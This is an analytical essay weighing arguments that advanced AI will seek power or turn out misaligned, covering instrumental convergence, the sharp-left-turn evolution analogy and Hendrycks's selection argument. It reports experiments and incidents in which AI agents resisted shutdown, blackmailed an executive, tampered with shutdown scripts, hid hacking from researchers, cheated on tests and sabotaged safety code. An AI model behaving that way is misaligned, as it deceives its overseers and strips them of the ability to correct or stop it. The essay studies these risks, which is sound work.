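His case rests on what developers select for. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so survival comes before everything else in biology. Developers select weights, designs and data according to how well the resulting system does its tasks. Nothing in this process rewards a particular system for continuing to exist. A large application may run dozens of models for a few seconds each, and none of them persists as an individual. A fleet of machines can pool what each has learned, so the knowledge lasts even if a machine is lost.

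Drexler thinks that even very ambitious projects could work the way large organisations do. Some models would propose plans, others would criticise the plans, and people would choose between them. Other systems would then carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and still others would monitor the results. Greater intelligence would improve every part of this arrangement, and no part would need a long-term goal of its own.

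He does not conclude that AI is safe. Language models learn from text by and about people who fear death and want power, and can reproduce those patterns when a situation prompts them to. He worries more about systems that become extremely good at giving people what they seem to want, as social media feeds already do, while weakening their judgement and independence.

Drexler says his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he has only to show that some designs do not. This is too generous to his own side, because Ngo claimed a significant chance of disaster without a concerted effort to prevent it, which is compatible with the existence of safe designs. The practical question is whether developers will use those designs when customers will pay for agents that act alone. In 2020, Ngo was least confident in his claim about autonomous agents. Companies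 have deliberately built such agents since then, although an agent that works on a task for a day is still far from one with plans for the world.

### The reply from instrumental convergence

A system can have a reason to survive without an evolved survival instinct. A system told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so staying on is a means to getting the coffee. Money, computing power and freedom from interference also help with this and almost any other task. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek these few things. Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008 and Bostrom developed it in 2012.

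Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, uses the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton thinks a moderately intelligent system would decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that this was not what people meant. Pinker similarly argues that a machine brilliant enough to carry out such a plan could not misunderstand the request so badly. But Hinton still worries that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. He says that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have been given, and that a much smarter one would often take control because that is how to get things done.

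Drexler accepts instrumental convergence but stresses its condition, which is that the system really does pursue final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two further gaps by separating three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
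- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to seek power.
- They are likely to seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. An argument that AI threatens humanity needs the third claim, but most defences establish only the first.

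Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorems in 2021. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and they define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total reward the agent can get from *s* onwards under the best plan. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power for most reward functions, and that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal.

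A small example shows what "most" means. Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good, or walk into room A or room B and stay there. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, and staying on is the best choice in four of them. With nine rooms, staying on is best in nine cases out of ten.

Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. With ninety of these and nine rooms, the same counting makes Dreamland the best choice in ten cases out of eleven. Either developers can make AI safe by adding harmless states, or a sensible agent would see that these states are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what real agents will do. Developers also don't pick reward functions by shuffling them. And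 the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the further step, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad shows that nobody has proved Ngo's third claim, not that it is false, and a safety argument needs only a serious chance that it is true. In his bank example, Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values that outweigh the money. The danger from a powerful AI likewise depends on whether it has such values and how much weight it gives them. Instrumental convergence explains how a misaligned system could become dangerous without any instinct to dominate, but it cannot establish that systems will be misaligned, so the third claim still needs its own evidence.

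### What have recent models done?

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that modern systems won't misread instructions as crudely as the machines in the thought experiments do. But it only shows what a model says in conversation, and models acting as agents have behaved worse.

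Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments by Anthropic and two safety research groups, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented their actions and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, models handling a fictional company's email discovered that the executive who planned to replace them was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Palisade found that some models tampered with a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. Chin attributes such behaviour to systems pursuing goals with tools and some awareness of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

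Drexler's explanation, that models imitate the people in their training text, fits many of the same results, but the two explanations sometimes predict different behaviour. A system that tries to survive only so that it can do its task should step aside for a replacement that would do the task better, while one that imitates human fear might not. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats earlier findings as single and often qualitative observations, and proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions instead. If a model favours upgrades in general but argues against the one that would replace it, the merits of the upgrade cannot explain the difference.

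Researchers designed most of these tests to provoke bad behaviour. *Institutional AI* (January 2026) cited a systematic review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in existing systems. The paper suggested that these systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough for it.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Ma reports that they had been told to find a way to exploit a software flaw, but they also worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers.

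This is much better evidence for instrumental convergence than for a second species. Collaboration and concealment would both have helped the agents with their assignment, so a drive to dominate isn't needed to explain them. The agents cooperated in large numbers, but they were working on the same evaluation, so their common interest could have come from the task rather than from loyalty to other AI. Heylighen's claim that models will not produce unethical plans looks hard to sustain. However, breaking into a website during a test falls far short of the power-seeking in Thorstad's third claim, and the agents' instructions had pointed them towards hacking.

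### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton accepts the species comparison and has tried to draw a remedy from it. He says that smarter things tend to be in charge of dumber things (GZERO Media, 2025). In August 2025 he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that any intelligent agent will soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He criticised technology companies for trying to keep humans dominant and AI submissive, which he thinks cannot work with machines much smarter than people (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). A mother controlled by her baby, he said, is the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one.

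A baby and its mother are one of a few cases in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. Some fungi, which have no brains, make ants climb to a good height for spreading spores, and elected politicians give orders to scientists who are cleverer than they are. The second example suggests that institutions can also keep the more intelligent party in check, although politicians and scientists are much closer in ability than a baby and its mother.

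The proposal has one clear advantage over trying to keep AI submissive, because it addresses AI's goals, where the second-species argument is weakest and the danger is greatest. But the comparison with mothers doesn't show developers how to shape those goals. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said that evolution had put enormous effort into these instincts, so that mothers cannot bear the sound of their babies crying and hormones reward them for nurturing. Evolution did this because babies carry their mothers' genes. AI has no such stake in people, so developers would have to produce the care through training, with the same imperfect tools that made Ngo worry about misaligned goals.

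A baby's control over its mother is also limited. It can get her to feed it, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. An AI that cared for people as a mother does might keep them safe and still make the important decisions for them, so Ngo's fourth claim could come true even if the AI were kind. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that Hinton's proposal was "the wrong way to frame it" and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, ABC17 News reported.

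At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton himself also questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. He had suggested an answer in Las Vegas, where he said that most caring AI mothers would not want to remove the instinct because they would not want people to die. This is instrumental convergence working in people's favour. An agent that wants to protect someone has a reason to keep that goal, since the protection might stop without it. But an agent whose care was slightly wrong would have the same reason to resist correction.

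## Does human evolution show how trained AI will turn out?

Ngo's third claim, that powerful AI will have goals people do not want, needs evidence about how training shapes a system. Many safety writers have looked for that evidence in human evolution, comparing evolution to the training process and the human species to the trained model.

Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. It produced people who want sweet food, sex and friendship, and hardly anyone who wants to maximise copies of their own genes. For most of prehistory the difference mattered little, because sweet foods such as fruit provided energy and sex often led to children. Then people invented calorie-free sweeteners and reliable contraception, which let them satisfy the same wants without getting calories or having children. By the same reasoning, developers who train a model towards a target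 may get a model that wants something else that coincided with the target during training. They might not find out until the model has options it didn't have in training.

### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the comparison a technical vocabulary. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for those that score well by some standard inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, is an optimiser because it searches for weights that improve the model's score. The model it finds may do no searching, like the bottle cap, but training could also produce a model that does its own, for instance by predicting the results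 of several plans and picking the best. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

A mesa-optimiser involves two standards, the one trainers use to score the model and the one the model uses to choose its actions. Suppose an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would score the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to look for red things will walk competently to the furniture.

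Evolution plays a small part in this paper, whose main arguments are about machine learning. It stands for the training algorithm, and human brains stand for mesa-optimisers. A decision not to have children may be a case where what people pursue conflicts with what evolution selects for. A footnote says that the comparison will not survive intense scrutiny, but calls it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen.

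One of them concerns when training would produce a model that searches at all. Imagine *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own strategy, and a training process that can do a total of *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of strategies still in contention. A model that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*) to build, and whatever remains has to be shared among all the situations. Each situation therefore gets

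(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and training should favour the *x* that makes this largest. Say that *P* is 1,000 and that a planner worth 10 bits costs 500. With ten situations, each gets 100 bits without the planner and only 60 with it. With a thousand situations, each gets 1 bit without the planner and 10.5 with it. This is a toy model, as the paper says, but it suggests why plants manage with fixed responses while animals that meet many different problems have brains.

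Another argument is that a model's goal might differ from its trainers' because training selects for behaviour, and so cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour. A proxy goal also takes less reasoning to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain would avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation.

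### The sharp left turn

Evolution became much more important to the argument in 2022, when Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described a "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that some AI's abilities will at some point generalise far beyond its training, to physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need training in each field, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineers. At the same moment, its good behaviour would turn out to be shallow. Soares calls human evolution "the central analogy". Our ancestors could not reason about genetic fitness, and when their descendants became able to, they did not start eating and having sex for its sake, and they invented condoms.

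Soares also proposes a mechanism in which many kinds of training push a system towards accurate beliefs and effective plans, because these have a common logical structure, but nothing equally strong pulls its goals towards the ones people prefer. He imagines a company that trains its systems to let certain characters remove them from video games. The company concludes that the systems will accept being switched off. After the left turn, their skills carry over to the real world, but their willingness to be switched off does not, because staying on helps with almost any goal.

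The human case therefore has to support both a sudden leap in ability and a failure of alignment during that leap. Soares defends relying on it as the one real example we have of intelligence developing. He admits that most of the early warnings he would expect have already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI passing certain levels of ability without a left turn, though he cannot specify those levels in advance.

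### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, took the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies on the comparison with evolution. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book first argues that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, and later that a superhuman AI with strange preferences would pursue them persistently and defeat us. Without chapter 4's explanation of why the preferences would be strange, a reader could accept everything else in the book and still hope for a friendly superintelligence.

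The chapter's examples include the peacock's tail and sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. Nobody who knew only the rules of natural selection could have predicted either. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that the small gap between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them widened after a "technological upgrade" gave people Oreos and Doritos.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a mechanism in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have understood winter, so selection gave them an urge to hide nuts rather than a plan for surviving. They think gradient descent likewise reinforces whatever is easiest to strengthen. For example, users and raters rewarded chatbots for flattery, and the chatbots ended up with something like an impulse to flatter, even when a user was sliding into psychosis.

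Chatbots' flattery is better evidence than the squirrels, since it comes from the same kind of training that people are worried about. But the book concludes that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however anyone trains it. A chatbot that seeks approval differs from what its developers intended in a small and fairly predictable way. This supports near certainty of disaster only if the difference will grow enormously as AI becomes more capable, and the main illustration of that is still human evolution.

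### Was the human leap a special case?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that our ancestors' abilities took off for a reason that does not apply to AI. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Human culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person goes through about 1.2 billion updates for every evolutionary step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches their successors, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

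Once culture could accumulate, an enormous amount of learning that had previously been wasted became useful. AI developers do not waste learning on that scale, because they use most of their computing power for one large training run rather than for millions of small learners that they delete before the next step. Pope therefore sees no comparable store of wasted learning that AI could start to use. He still thinks AI could advance quickly, by doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but he expects that to be less abrupt and to leave room for experiments along the way.

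Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this explanation is incomplete. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that human knowledge grew because people could judge which ideas made sense and build on the good ones, as well as pass them on. An AI that could do all of this by itself might go as far beyond present human knowledge as we have gone beyond ancient Egypt. A commenter on Pope's essay pointed out that people's abilities jumped again after the invention of farming, long after culture began.

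In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the inference itself, calling it quite a leap to say that evolution cannot serve as evidence for anything because we can explain one development in human history. He argues that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases. Pope's rule is too strict as a ban on analogies, but his method is sound. Once we know what caused a sudden advance, we can ask whether AI development contains that cause or a similar one. Byrnes suggests another cause, but evidence about apes cannot show whether AI has it.

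### Genes, brains and weights

The critics' main objection to the other half of Soares's argument is that evolution never adjusted a human mind directly. It adjusted genes, which built a brain with certain learning rules and certain pleasures and pains, and each person's experience did the rest. Gradient descent changes the weights themselves, and the weights produce the behaviour. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare this to the difference between training a network and training an algorithm that will then train a network. Surprises are only to be expected in the second case, and they tell us little about the first. (The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by noting that critics think their work will destroy the world.)

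Pope also concludes that people who prefer sweets to fruit today grew up near supermarkets, and their brains learned in that environment. Ancient humans' brains learned in a different one. The comparison is therefore between two sets of brains that learned in two environments, whereas the usual story describes one system that trained in one environment and then misbehaved in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference between genes and weights but say it makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the online supplement, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. They argue that this is too little for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so selection sometimes produced people who really care about honesty as a shortcut. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns in a model's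 weights, which makes the shortcut less necessary. A model can learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

They may be right, but this is a different argument from the one about sucralose. If swapping genes for weights changes the outcome that much, human evolution is a poor basis for predicting either good or bad results from gradient descent. The explanation of honesty is also uncertain because, according to the same page, biologists are still exploring guesses about how human values evolved.

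### Is a lifetime a better comparison?

Several critics would compare training with what one person learns between birth and adulthood. Byrnes prefers this too, although he is much more worried than Pope. The two comparisons match the parts up differently:

| In AI | If evolution stands for training | If a lifetime stands for training |
|---|---|---|
| What the trainers score | Reproductive success | Innate rewards, such as pleasure and pain |
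| The training run | Selection over many generations | One person's learning |
| The trained model | The human species | An adult |
| The code that sets up training | No clear counterpart | The genome |

Comparing AI training to a human lifetime, rather than to evolution, looks more hopeful at first. Barnett and colleagues observe that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in such cases you get what you train for. There are also billions of human lifetimes to study, with different upbringings and results, whereas humans evolved only once.

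Byrnes uses the same comparison to make a new case for the worry. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wants people to reproduce successfully, so she gives them a dislike of injury and a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa, and finds that they do well. When she returns in 2025, people are exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Although Ev chose every innate drive herself, she is surprised because people kept inventing options that did not exist during her tests.

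AI developers don't have to leave their systems unsupervised for 100,000 years. Byrnes says that close supervision would make a real difference, though he doubts that people will keep up once AI systems make discoveries for themselves. His version of the argument is better than the original because it identifies something developers can control, which is how long a system learns and acts before anyone checks on it.

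### Could evolution have made us care about fitness?

Nobody had a concept of genetic fitness until very recently, so no early humans cared about fitness as such. Selection can only favour variants that exist, so it could not have favoured people who cared about it. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that early humans could not learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so evolution would have had to build the whole idea into them.

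In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a review of the book's central argument, Carlsmith points out that language models are in a very different position from evolving humans because they read an enormous amount of human writing at the start of training and must learn early on what people mean by "helpful" and "honest". That makes these concepts more likely to shape what the models aim at.

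Carlsmith himself says that knowing what a word means is not the same as caring about it. Soares had made the point more sharply by noting that people today understand genetic fitness, yet even the most intelligent don't want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about descendants. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to correct its own goals once it understands ours. It is weaker against Carlsmith, because humans learned about fitness after their desires were already in place, whereas a model has the concept of helpfulness while its trainers are still rewarding it. But trainers can reward only what they see, so a model that wants to help and a model that wants to seem helpful earn the same reward whenever the person rating them can't tell the difference.

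Carlsmith accepts that AI motives may well remain strange, but he doubts that strange motives must be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of an AI that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can, for which a small error in the goal could be catastrophic. But an AI could have odd reasons for following instructions and refusing chances to seize power without causing a catastrophe, as long as it does refuse in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats in pictures, which makes mistakes no human would make but is still reliable enough to use. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to depend in this way on alien minds that are smarter than we are.

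### One case, read two ways

Critics also disagree about whether humans are an example of failure. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that human intelligence was a huge success by evolution's measure, since there are far more humans than there would have been without it. If intelligence regularly worked against reproduction, he says, we should find signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly went extinct, or the ruins of cities built by early relatives of elephants, but we don't.

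The missing ruins are weak evidence, because no other species seems to have developed advanced technology, whether or not it then died out. Cannell's point about numbers is stronger, although Byrnes notes that most countries now have birth rates well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population stable. He adds that if people wanted to maximise their genetic legacy, men would offer their life savings to donate sperm. Byrnes thinks it is pointless to ask whether Ev would be pleased, since she is fictional and we can give her any goal we like. The same problem applies to real evolution, because it had no intentions.

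The book makes a claim about how often something happens, but a single case can show only that it is possible. Machine learning offers many more cases. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the optimist, Simplicia, says that experience flatly contradicts the idea that training for something doesn't produce it, because people train systems for very specific tasks all the time. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* answers the book by comparing training with the work of a breeder, who chooses a trait in advance and usually gets it. But breeders also get traits they didn't choose. For example, breeding bulldogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

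### Experiments on unintended generalisation

Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that the book has almost no evidence from real models. They review six cases from its online supplement, including a model that cheated on coding tasks and Grok's antisemitic outbursts, and reply that all of them are recognisably human failings, not alien ones. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who learns from such incidents should also learn from the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Both sides can keep citing such examples indefinitely. Experiments can do more, because researchers can change one feature of the training and see what happens.

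Betley, Tan and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, an automatic grader rated about 20% of its answers as misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

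They also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws alone did not cause the first model's misalignment. The most likely explanation is that the first model learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly give bad code to a person who trusted it, and became more like that assistant in general.

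This result complicates both sides' arguments. Gradient descent directly controlled every weight, as Pope and Barnett and colleagues stress, and narrow training still changed the model's behaviour in areas that nobody had scored. But the model did not develop anything as unforeseeable as a peacock's tail. It acted like a villain familiar from human writing, which fits Carlsmith's view that human concepts shape how models generalise, though they evidently can do so for the worse.

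Developers would not normally teach a model to sabotage its users, so a second experiment comes closer to the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training programme. The score depended on passing the tests, and the model learned to pass them without solving the problems. It also misbehaved in other ways, and when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

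Experiments on AI models now show that training can produce tendencies its designers did not want, so that claim no longer depends on human examples such as condoms and sucralose. Developers can also act on these results, because changing an instruction removed much of the harm, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with one detail changed. Soares expects alignment that has held up well to collapse when a system's abilities increase sharply. That is harder to test, because an experiment on a model that people can still correct can't rule it out. Human evolution remains the main evidence for his prediction, and Pope's and Carlsmith's objections to that evidence still apply.

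## Does natural selection already favour selfish AI?

Anthropic's experiment on cheating followed one model through its training. But companies train many models and versions, copy some widely and drop others, so a bad tendency that arises in training can become more or less common afterwards. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in interviews between 2016 and 2019 that natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first, unless people programmed them correctly. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, developed this worry into a full argument in the paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

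Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He therefore concludes that the most influential future AI systems could have selfish tendencies. In later slides, Hendrycks (2024) made the same argument with fewer hedges, predicting that future AI agents "will" have such tendencies and that some misalignment is inevitable.

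### From competition to selection

The first premise starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects variation because banks, armies and game studios want different things from AI, which would lead to many kinds of agent rather than one dominant system. In his account, heredity only requires that each generation of systems resemble the one before, so a model trained from scratch still counts if its developers reuse an earlier design or dataset. Systems differ in fitness because customers adopt some more than others, and rivals imitate the popular ones.

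He supports this reading with an equation that George Price published in 1970, which describes how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *W*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w*. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes during copying, where Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. The equation doesn't refer to genes, so it works for software too.

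Suppose half of all AI agents evade human oversight (*z* = 1) and half do not (*z* = 0). If each evader leaves three copies and each of the others leaves one, evaders will make up three quarters of the next generation, and the first term is +0.25. If developers then repair one in three of the evaders' copies, the second term is −0.25 and the share stays at half. If customers instead prefer the agents that don't evade oversight, and copy those three times as often, the first term is −0.25. The equation is true in all three cases. It shows that AI can evolve but not which traits will spread, so Hendrycks needs his second premise.

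He also has to show that selection will be strong enough to matter. He says this depends on how many different agents there are, how quickly they change and how fiercely their makers compete. In his most extreme example, war, leaders who believe they will certainly lose unless they hand their weapons over to AI may accept a 10% chance of losing control of it.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the contrast between Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and later systems. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, whereas today's neural networks are much more capable and much harder to understand. Developers did accept less transparency in exchange for capability. This shows that customers will tolerate opaque systems if they perform better, but it doesn't show whether they will tolerate disobedient ones.

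### What does "selfish" mean here?

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an individual spread its own information, which may be genes, weights or code, often at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon lose out. Lions don't need to understand this to behave selfishly, and an AI can be selfish in the same sense without wanting anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits in AI as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". Its examples include an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less interpretable successor.

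This definition covers a great deal. Hendrycks counts an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless as selfish, and on that standard so was the power loom. It is therefore fairly easy to show that AI will be selfish in this sense, and less alarming than it sounds. He gets to the alarming cases by listing traits that he thinks could help many different AI systems to spread:

- being useful to the people who use it
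- appearing more useful than it is
- being hard to switch off
- gaining influence and resources

The third item does not require an AI to plan its own survival. A company might have two equally good systems, one that it can remove in an afternoon and one that is built into its payroll, stock control and customer records. When its budget is cut, it will drop the first. Hendrycks makes a similar point about rules. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and has extra options when nobody is monitoring it.

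Natural selection also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and ants that never breed, so Hendrycks considers whether it could make AI kind to people. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, and he doubts humans will have much to offer AI that is better than them at everything. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper loses. AI systems may be closely related to each other but not to us. Selection between groups can favour cooperation within a group, but a group of AIs might do better without human members. Hendrycks concludes that these mechanisms would encourage AIs to help each other and might make them treat us worse.

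### Hendrycks's countermeasures

Hendrycks thinks people can resist these pressures, though he doesn't trust any single method to do it. One approach is to give AI systems better objectives, for example by having them simulate a parliament in which different moral theories bargain and vote. But he warns that an objective may reward an AI for passing tests rather than for behaving well. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions only during tests, and an AI that could detect testing could similarly behave well only when tested.

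He therefore also proposes controls inside the system. An "artificial conscience" would be a separate module that vetoes immoral actions before the agent takes them, and other tools would inspect a network for signs of deception. Outside the system, he wants regulation like that of aviation, and coalitions of AIs that restrain any member that tries to seize power. He calls such a coalition a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the members turned against people.

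He ends by recommending that people fund safety research, withhold rights from AI for several decades and avoid building systems that can suffer, and seek international cooperation to reduce competition. The second recommendation is meant to keep people free to decide which AIs to copy and which to delete, which they could not do if they had to respect an AI's rights.

### Cowen asks for a model

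The economist Tyler Cowen replied soon after the paper appeared, in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution titled *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built one. He called for a model with two simple features.

The first was human choice. People were already switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they liked it better, so AI would evolve to please its users, at least for a while. Some might want a ruthless assistant, but Cowen did not look for ruthlessness when hiring and doubted that everyone else did.

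The second was contracts. An employer who can't watch an employee all day can tie pay to results. Economists have found that an employee who doesn't mind risk will, in principle, work as hard as the employer wishes if they bear all the gains and losses from their own effort. A cautious employee needs steadier pay and so will slack off a little. Cowen suggested that people could deal with AI in the same way, at least early on, and could stop investing in systems that did no work.

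Cowen's first point exposes a gap in Hendrycks's argument. Hendrycks puts usefulness at the top of his list of successful traits but never works out how much it would count against the harmful ones. Still, an AI can please people without serving their interests. Heylighen, who agrees that selection makes AI submissive, reports that chatbots have encouraged some users in delusions and even suicide by going along with whatever they said. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a competitive dynamic it calls "survival of the most addictive", in which customers' own choices leave them worse off.

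The point about contracts is weaker. Pay motivates a worker who wants money and can't simply take it, and courts and police enforce the agreement. An AI may want nothing its owner can offer, in which case it needs no contract, or it may be able to get what it wants without honouring the contract.

Cowen also criticised Hendrycks's evidence. Hendrycks had used two stories to show how incentives can backfire. In one, a dog in Paris got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. In the other, people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Cowen thought the first story was a freak case and the second was probably false. The main argument doesn't depend much on either, because both are about badly chosen rewards rather than natural selection. Cowen's complaint that Hendrycks lacked a model was more serious, and researchers have since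 built several models, including the one in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich (2024) gave the most detailed philosophical reply in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this shows much, because a population can meet the conditions fully or barely. They describe this difference in terms borrowed from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith.

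In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in an imaginary space with several dimensions. One is how faithfully individuals copy themselves. Another is whether a few specialised cells do all the reproducing, as eggs and sperm do in animals. A third is how smoothly fitness varies, so that a small change in an organism usually makes a small difference to its success. A fourth is how far success depends on an individual's own features and not on luck or position. (Hendrycks has an example of this last one. Internet Explorer kept many users for years because Microsoft required it for certain websites and would not let people remove it.)

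Populations that score highly on most dimensions are "paradigmatic" cases of natural selection, and those that score poorly are "marginal". Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without changing. Empires are marginal for a different reason, since some grow at the expense of others but it is hard to say when one of them has had offspring. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from the paradigmatic cases in several ways:

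| Dimension | Typical case in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Often deliberate changes by developers |
| Size of each change | Mostly small | Often a large redesign |
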